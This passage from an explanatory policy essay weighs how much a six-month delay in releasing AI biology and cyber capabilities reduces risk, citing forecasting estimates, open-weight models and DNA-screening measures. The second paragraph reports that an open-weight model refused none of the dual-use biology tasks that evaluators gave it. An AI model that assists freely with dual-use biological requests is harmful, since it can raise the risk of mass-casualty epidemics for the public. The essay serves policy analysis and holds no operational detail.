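Vetted biologists with a six-month lead could therefore do valuable research, but they are unlikely to protect many people before attackers catch up, so *r* in the formula would be close to zero. The delay would still prevent some harm while it lasted. The Forecasting Research Institute's specialists thought that AI as good as top virologists at troubleshooting would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. If one capability caused that whole increase, delaying it by six months would avoid a 0.6% chance of such an epidemic, saving at least 600 lives on average.

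In cybersecurity, a well-used delay can permanently reduce what the capability is good for, but in biology a delay mostly postpones the danger. Over ten years, a six-month delay removes only one-twentieth of the added risk, unless governments or companies use it to put other protections in place. The delay may also be short. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the dual-use ones evaluators gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

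But someone who downloads an open-weight model to make a biological weapon still lacks a laboratory, materials, and the practical skill that AI did not clearly supply in the trial with novices. A criminal who downloads a model that can write exploits has almost everything needed to use them. An open-weight substitute may therefore end most of the benefit of restriction in cybersecurity, but the physical obstacles in biology would remain, and governments can strengthen them. Hersman points out that developers and governments lack an established way to share information about biological threats like the one they have for cyberattacks, and they could set one up within months. A law requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers would still work after open-weight models caught up.
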